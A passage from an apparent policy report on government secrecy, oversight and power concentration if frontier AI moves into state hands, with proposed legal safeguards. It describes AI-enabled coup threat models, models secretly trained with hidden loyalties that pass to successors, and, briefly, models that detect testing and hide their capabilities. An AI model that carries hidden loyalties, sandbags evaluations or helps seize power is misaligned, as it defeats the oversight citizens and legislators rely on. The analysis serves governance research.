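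In February 1944 Stimson and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, because the project had grown too expensive to hide. They briefed four senators in June. The seven agreed to get the money through Congress without a debate. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, in May 1945, after the army had spent most of the $2 billion. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

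By the summer of 1945, the secrecy had left most American legislators knowing far less about the atomic bomb than Stalin's government did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that June, and other informants had been passing on information for years.

The Manhattan Project's staff had doubts, as many AI researchers do today, but could not take them to the public. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, delayed the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. Groves kept the petition classified after the war.

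Secrecy was far easier to justify in 1945 than it would be in an ordinary year, because the United States was at war and its leaders had feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The government published a long account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report explained the physics and the organisation but left out the details of how to build a bomb. Officials had evidently managed to separate the facts citizens needed from those a rival could use.

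The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made part of the wartime system permanent, but under civilian control. A new Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories and plants from the army. Private companies could not own the material for a bomb, and information about nuclear weapons was automatically secret. To oversee the commission, Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". This was a great improvement on wartime oversight, which had been limited to seven briefed leaders and a few visitors. But the committee did much of its work in private and became one of nuclear energy's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

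Civilian control did not stop officials from hiding embarrassing facts. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project injected 18 people with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. An Atomic Energy Commission memo of April 1947 told staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Most of the details remained hidden until the 1990s. Current rules forbid classifying information to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders cannot easily enforce them without knowing what the documents contain.

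### Secrecy around the June 2026 order

Some decisions about private AI models are already secret. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their advanced cyber capabilities. Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" (Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). A developer can help the government choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that may use the model before the public can.

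The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline, so other companies had good reason to cooperate. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, reports that the government approved more than 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 without disclosing how it had chosen them. It also quotes Sam Altman, whose company had limited the release of its own model at the government's request: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

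The government has sensible reasons to keep the tests classified. They might reveal software flaws that the NSA knows about, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Keeping the rules for taking part secret is harder to justify. According to Protect Democracy, when the White House had finished the rules in August, an official told reporters that it would not "broadcast them to everyone" merely because they were unclassified. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for their release.

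On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the government's records on its framework for reviewing AI before release, and on 1 September it sued. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them as the seven-page framework itself, a seven-page draft executive order, and 46 pages of correspondence telling AI companies which partners the government had approved.

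The government gave several grounds for its refusal, including confidential business information in the lists of partners. It also withheld the framework under the exemption for classified national-security information, although the official had spoken in August as if the document were unclassified. The two positions may be compatible, since officials can classify a document after someone requests it. A citizen cannot tell from them whether the contents are dangerous or merely inconvenient, but a judge could examine the records in private and decide.

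Protect Democracy also alleges that Congress has not seen the rules. If so, legislators know less about this framework than the companies it covers. The secrecy applies only to the release of models, and the companies still publish a great deal about them. But the secrecy is evidence of how officials behave when frontier AI becomes a national-security matter, and they might behave the same way if they ran the training themselves.

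The draft AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress would also limit disclosure. Non-public information that a company submitted would be exempt from federal, state, local and tribal disclosure laws, so a journalist could not use a records request to get the company's report of an incident. The secretary of homeland security would have to report to Congress after each emergency order, explaining the finding behind it and naming the company, but would not have to publish the report. The company would have to tell its users, though, so the shutdown of a popular model would be hard to keep secret for long.

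### What companies already hide

The public sees only part of what private companies do, which is the best reply to the worry about state secrecy. No one outside OpenAI had reason to know about the research prototype involved in the July break-in until the company described it. Companies keep stronger models for internal use and seldom publish enough to calculate how much computation went into training them. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to companies, whereas a citizen can ask a federal agency for records and sue if it refuses.

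Private employers can also discourage staff from talking. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after the reports. California's whistleblower protections now make some kinds of retaliation illegal, but they are most useful to employees who report serious risks to officials, and much of what the public might want to know does not involve such risks.

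Most of the openness described above is also voluntary or very new. OpenAI could have refused to let METR read its transcripts, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. If companies became more secretive as the stakes rose, a move into government would hide less from the public than it would today.

Even so, a company's secrets are easier to expose than a government's. A former employee who reveals them may face a ruinous lawsuit but usually not prison. A company also has to sell something eventually, and its customers then find out roughly what its models can do. A classified laboratory does not need customers, so it could use its best model for years without releasing it.

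### Whether internal oversight is enough

Government agencies also answer to overseers whom private companies can ignore. Congress controls agencies' budgets and can summon their officials to testify. Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse from inside, and the Government Accountability Office audits agencies for Congress. Many of these overseers have security clearances, so a classified programme could be hidden from the public and still face more scrutiny than a private laboratory whose directors are friends of its chief executive.

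The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records is a discouraging example, because its overseers knew about the programme for years but it changed only after the public found out. A secret court had approved it since 2006, and the intelligence committees received briefings on it. Two senators on one of the committees warned that the government was using a secret interpretation of the law, but they could not say what it was. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection a month later.

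Governments can also obstruct or dismiss their internal overseers. The defense secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, though Congress must receive the reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice and explanation. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In Britain, the prime minister must clear reports by Parliament's intelligence committee before publication. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, well after a general election.

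Internal oversight still has some value despite these cases. Auditors can stop ordinary waste, and officials may behave better because an inspector might visit. But anyone judging a secret AI programme would also need to understand the technology, and most independent experts would have no access to the programme.

### The security case for secrecy

Some secrets about frontier AI are worth keeping. A thief who copied a model's weights would get the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing, and stolen code and research notes could help a rival build its own model. In June, a national-security memo from President Trump told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries while working more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

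A state laboratory could protect model weights in ways that would be awkward for a business. It could keep the model off the internet, vet every employee and search people as they left. A company that serves millions of customers has to connect its models to the outside world. Government custody would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it, since the atomic spies had passed the army's security checks and the NSA lost its own hacking tools.

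The government can guard a model's weights without hiding that the model exists, how many serious accidents it has had, or who may order its use. Test results are the hardest case, because they can help both the public and an attacker. In June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". That might have helped a foreign spy, since it suggested that the systems had serious flaws, but it was also among the clearest evidence Americans had of what a private company's model could do. If the model had belonged to the NSA, the result would probably have been classified, and Warner could not have repeated it in public without the agency's permission.

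## Concentration of power, and rules that would bind the state

The last premise of the displacement argument is that the few officials controlling a hidden AI programme would face fewer checks on how they used it. In the worst case, they could use it to take over the country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, give the fullest account of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who seized power in the past needed many helpers, and that advanced AI could do those helpers' work.

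### Why seizing power has needed so many people

Scholars often model a coup as a coordination problem, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a forum essay that gives an overview of the subject. Each soldier or official has to guess what the others will do, because they could go to prison for joining a coup that fails or be killed for resisting one that succeeds. A plot that looks likely to fail therefore loses supporters.

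On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some commanders refused orders, and within three hours legislators had entered the building and voted down the decree. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

American law protects this kind of refusal. Brookings' *When told to break the law must feds just follow orders* explains that service members must disobey illegal orders and that a 2017 law bars anyone from compelling civil servants to obey them. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, adds that subordinates may fear prosecution under a later president or find an order repugnant. An AI system has no career to protect and cannot go to prison. Unless its developers train it to refuse, it may carry out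 an order that a person in the same job would resist.

The computing power to run a very large staff of AI agents already exists. A model with a trillion active weights uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to generate a token. At 10 per cent of peak speed, a cautious figure for inference, 100,000 H100s could generate 5 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 agents producing 50 tokens a second each. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 1.7 million such agents, compared with the two million or so civilians who work for the US government. In most cases, though, the agents probably could not yet do those people's jobs.

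### Exclusive access and hidden loyalties

A leader or small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI models could plan, persuade and hack better than the courts, legislators and journalists trying to stop them. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a forum post, applies this argument to Anthropic's Mythos, which is already skilled at breaking into computers. Armies do not yet depend on fully autonomous weapons, but once they do, someone with a much better hacking model might disable some of the weapons and take control of others without having to win over any soldiers.

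Davidson and his colleagues also worry about whom an AI system is loyal to. A head of state might openly demand systems that obey the office-holder rather than the law. Or someone inside the project might secretly train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person. If that model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, so tampering by a few people could affect systems that the whole government used years later.

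The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that secretly favours an AI company or another outsider, but much less incentive to look for one that secretly favours the president.

All of this is a forecast about systems more capable and more widely used than today's. South Korea is evidence that human refusal can stop a leader, but nobody has yet used AI to overcome such refusal. Smaller abuses would need less capable models. For example, a government could use AI to search everyone's records for grounds to prosecute its opponents, a search that now takes more investigators than it can spare.

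### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes merging the leading Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work. Its main reason is the risk of a coup. It calls centralisation "probably net bad" and says that nobody should be very confident that it would be good.

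Competition spreads power because a company with rivals has to sell its best models or lose customers. Rivals also employ people who can recognise misconduct and have a reason to expose it. A single project would face neither pressure. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since a president has time to supervise one project but not five.

A ban that exempted the state would concentrate power even more than a merger would, because companies could not train anything new. Forethought suggests making a dominant project sell the weights of any model that took a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, where effective compute accounts for better algorithms. Even at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a state programme that bought no more chips would come close to that tenfold gap during a two-year ban. At the fastest rate, it would far exceed it.

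The best argument for a single project is that each additional one is another chance of disaster. If each of n projects has an independent probability p of losing control of a dangerous model, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the risk from each project, is 2 per cent, the total risk is 2 per cent for one project and nearly 10 per cent for five. In practice, p would also change with the number of projects. Companies that are racing may cut corners, which raises p, but they may also find each other's mistakes or compete to look responsible, which lowers it. A single project could keep repeating its mistakes because nobody outside it would be able to spot them.

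It is also unclear whether one project would reduce racing with China. Combining all Western chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to stop for safety research near the end. But China might respond by merging its own projects. A government that had justified a national project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target and might provoke more serious attacks. A government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. Forethought sees no reason why this would be impossible, though it says it has no special expertise in security.

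The conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. The Forethought analysis puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, at under 10 per cent. Someone who thought it was 50 per cent might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship if they also believed that a state project would be slower and more careful.

### Private power and public power

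Leaving AI with companies also concentrates power. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security), call the concentration of power, wealth and control "among tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI, but they reject Senator Sanders's plan for a 50 per cent public stake.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example from 2026 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers if a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system, then reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objects most to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. He wants a publicly supported research commons, open to scientists from many institutions, with enough chips to work at the frontier. A training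 ban would also stop that commons unless the law exempted it.

A state has elections, courts and a legislature that controls its budget, whereas customers cannot vote out a chief executive. Schneier and Sanders therefore expect public laboratories to be more open and responsive to the public than private ones. Davidson and his colleagues point out that the head of a private laboratory could also attempt a coup, perhaps by building a secret loyalty into the AI systems the company sells to the army.

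A president already commands the police and the army, which the head of an AI company would have to take control of. A government that misuses AI also controls the prosecutors who could charge a company for doing the same. The R Street Institute quotes Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation and fears that a state monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". A company with a monopoly could do this too, but it could not jail people who objected.

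*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread access is automatically safe. Anyone trying to show that concentration leads to disaster has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correcting it fail. That explanation will differ from one government to another.

### Two imagined governments

Suppose a country bans private frontier training and gives the work to one civilian agency. The legislature approves the agency's budget every year, and members of the opposition sit on a committee with cleared technical staff. The courts enforce their orders, and officials obey them. Then the president asks the agency to use its best model to find embarrassing facts about opposition candidates.

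The president would probably fail. An engineer could tell the committee, whose members would include the intended victims, and the legislature could cut off the project's funding. Voters would have the final say. In this country, a single project might well be safer than five competing companies, since it could protect the weights and take its time. But a legislature this capable could also regulate five companies well, so the country would gain less from merging them. The most serious remaining danger is a hidden loyalty that the committee's staff don't know how to find.

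Now suppose the president's party controls the legislature and doesn't question the president, who has dismissed the inspectors general and ignores inconvenient rulings. The defence ministry owns the project and keeps it secret. If the president makes the same request, the engineer can't safely report it to anyone, and the ministry can replace the engineer with an AI agent. Elections still take place, but one side has a far better model for surveillance and propaganda. Even if the project protects its weights perfectly from foreign thieves, that doesn't protect citizens from their own government, which controls the model.

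Several private companies would check a president's power better than a single ministry would, though not reliably. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 and won part of its case in court, but a president who ignored the courts could have punished it anyway. Rival companies might also compete to be the most obedient. They would still be harder to control quietly than a ministry, and their customers would have access to models almost as good as the government's.

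A country that designs a project for one of these governments may later elect a different one. If each election had a 10 per cent chance of producing an unchecked president, three elections would have a 27 per cent chance of producing at least one. A future president would inherit the models, the chips and the legal exemption, so legislators should design the project for a president they would not trust.

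### Rules for a state programme

Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of a single project matters much more than the choice between one project and several. In 2024 it had seen no plan for checks that looked nearly strong enough, and it asked what would stop a powerful project from ignoring those checks. The same question applies to each of the rules below, which would help roughly as follows.

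| Rule | Against exclusive access | Against the loss of human refusal | Against hidden loyalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause that covers the state | Much | Little | Some |
| Independent cleared inspectors | Some | Little | Much |
| Notice to legislators | Some | Some | Little |
| Separate builder and auditor | Little | Little | Much |
| Published safety results | Some | Little | Some |
| Expiry dates | Some | Some | Little |
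| Civilian control | Little | Some | Little |

#### A pause that covers agencies and contractors

If nobody may train a stronger model, the state cannot have one to itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would bind governments as well as companies. A national law could do the same by naming federal agencies and their contractors, and by banning public spending on prohibited training runs.

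Congress has stopped dangerous state work in this way before. In October 1992 it barred spending on nuclear tests for nine months and put strict conditions on later ones. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restriction but signed it because it was part of a larger spending bill. The United States then went more than 30 years without an explosive nuclear test. Other countries could detect an explosion, which made the law easy to police, and the end of the Cold War had made testing seem less urgent. Other countries cannot detect AI training in the same way, and the training has not come to seem less urgent.

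Exemptions are the most likely weakness. Another 1992 law let states fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous waste rules, but the president can exempt a site if doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the country. President Clinton used that power in 1995 for a secret air force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, after former workers had sued over the burning of toxic waste there. If a training pause had a similar clause, a president might exempt the laboratory that most needed to be paused. Congress could limit the damage by making any exemption expire within weeks unless both chambers approved it.

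A pause on training would also leave existing models in use. A government could still replace officials with these models, or keep better versions for itself than it sold to companies, so the other rules would matter even if every agency obeyed the pause.

#### Inspectors who do not work for the programme

To find a hidden loyalty in a model, inspectors would need its weights, its training data and records of who had changed them. Forethought proposes compulsory outside audits of any government-led project and more capacity for the Government Accountability Office to examine national-security AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies that can subpoena witnesses and documents.

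The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a close precedent. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants, and it has staff with security clearances at the main sites. The board cannot close a plant, but the energy secretary must respond publicly to its recommendations. When a 2018 department order restricted the board's access to information, Congress preserved the arrangement by strengthening the board's legal rights the following year.

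Inspectors of AI would have a harder job, because nobody has a reliable test for a secret loyalty. They would probably need AI to read millions of records, and if the programme supplied that AI, it could have the same secret loyalty. Hadshar, in a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, supports giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A legislature or court could then examine a model with tools that the executive had not chosen.

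#### Telling legislators, or asking them first

American intelligence agencies already have to keep two congressional committees informed of their work. In January 1986 President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and told the CIA's director not to notify the committees. Members of Congress found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported the secret contacts. The duty to inform the committees failed when it was most needed, because the president could ignore it and nobody outside the operation would know. In 1991 Congress tightened the law by requiring written approval for each covert action.

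For an AI programme, Congress could reduce that risk by giving the duty to several people, such as the project's director, chief engineer and chief auditor, and making each personally liable. A president would then have to silence all of them. The law should also require notice to the opposition's senior members, since a loyal majority might not act on a warning.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would go further and require Congress to approve advanced AI before the executive uses it in the functions most open to abuse. Of these rules, this one responds most directly to the loss of people who could refuse orders, because legislators could reject a plan to replace soldiers or prosecutors while people still held those jobs. Because the Supreme Court struck down vetoes by a single chamber in 1983, Congress would have to ban such uses in advance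 and then pass a new law to permit each one. A president could not get round the ban by vetoing an approval, since the veto would leave the ban in place.

Progress may be too fast for either rule. In an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson considers software improvements the most destabilising kind of AI progress, because they do not have to wait for new chips or data centres. A committee that received an annual report might read about a model several generations old. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, using the example of a framework for securing the Pentagon's AI, warns that when Congress gives an agency a hard problem, the work that determines whether the law has any effect happens quietly inside the executive months later.

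#### Separating the builder from the auditor

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an audit team and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at several checkpoints, such as before the first stage of training and the model's first internal use. They could continue only if a supermajority of a civilian board of technical experts approved, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Any staff member could stop a training run immediately, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior people.

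The United States learned the value of this separation from nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated it, and by the early 1970s critics thought it was neglecting safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation of civilian plants to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But the new commission did not regulate weapons plants, and the agencies that ran them continued to oversee their own safety until Congress created the 1988 board. Congress could easily leave the same gap in AI by creating a strict auditor for civilian models and none for military ones.

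Two agencies under one president may also be less separate than they look. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. The Government Accountability Office has better protection, since its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him or her. But in 1986 the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give executive powers to an official it can remove. The office could therefore audit an AI programme and publish its findings, but could not order the programme to stop.

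#### Publishing safety results

Forethought lists broad transparency about a project's capabilities and risk analyses as one possible check on the project. Publishing this information lets outside experts dispute it. It also makes exclusive access harder to hide, because citizens would know roughly how far ahead the state's models were.

Secret programmes can publish more than their managers usually want to. The nuclear safety board posts regular reports from its staff at weapons sites, describing leaks, broken equipment and failed drills without revealing how the weapons work. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs a confidential safety inquiry, in which witnesses can speak freely, and a separate investigation that produces a public report. An AI programme could also run both kinds of inquiry, so that engineers could admit mistakes in private and the public would still learn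 what went wrong.

Officials could undermine the rule by choosing easy tests. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that some models can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. A published score would then make a dangerous model look safe. Outsiders could not test an unreleased model, so the auditor, rather than the programme, should choose the tests and publish the results.

#### Expiry dates

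If a government's powers have an expiry date, it must seek approval again to keep them. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes expiry dates for any decision-making authority held by AI, and Forethought proposes including one in the plan for a government-led project.

The law behind the bulk collection of Americans' phone records expired on 1 June 2015, two years after a leak revealed the programme to the public. The deadline forced the Senate to vote on a reform that its leaders had opposed. Without the leak, the Senate would probably have renewed the law, as Congress had done several times before.

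An exemption for state AI should end unless both chambers of Congress vote to keep it, because a president who could renew it alone could keep it in force indefinitely. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. The law would also have to specify what happens to the weights, because the programme would still have a working model after its authority expired. An outside body could hold part of the encryption key from the start, so that the model would become unusable if Congress did not renew the exemption.

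#### Civilian control

Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project formed a federation in 1945 and supported the law that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. When the armed forces asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, President Truman refused, so the bombs stayed with the commission rather than the officers who would use them. But the military gained custody of most of the stockpile during the 1950s, as the stockpile grew and commanders argued that they might need the bombs at very short notice. A civilian AI agency would face the same argument about speed.

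Civilian control mainly guards against a coup by generals. It can increase the danger when the threat comes from an elected leader, as in South Korea, where some military officers resisted a civilian president. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be safer than a civilian minister, as long as the president could not replace all its members at once.

#### Replacing the refusal of soldiers and officials

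Most of these rules assume that someone inside the programme will notice an abuse and object. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will be able to. Forethought therefore wants research into "law-following AI", systems trained to obey the law as well as their instructions. It also proposes detailed logs of how the government uses AI, automatic warnings to oversight bodies, and a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command.

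Another safeguard is to require several people to approve a dangerous action. Under such a rule, no American nuclear officer can launch a missile alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so the rule restrains officers much more than the president. For AI, the second approval would have to come from someone the president could not dismiss, such as a judge.

Law-following AI has a similar weakness, because whoever controls a model's training can train it to stop refusing illegal orders. The law is also often unclear, and a model that refused too readily would be useless in a real emergency. Lawfare calls systems that would break the law whenever it helped their principal "AI henchmen", and warns that punishment could not deter them. Prosecutors can still punish the people who build or command such systems, but the threat deters those people only while they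 expect someone else to hold power one day. A government should therefore keep human soldiers and officials in the jobs where misuse of AI would be most dangerous until it has a stronger safeguard than a promise that the software will refuse.
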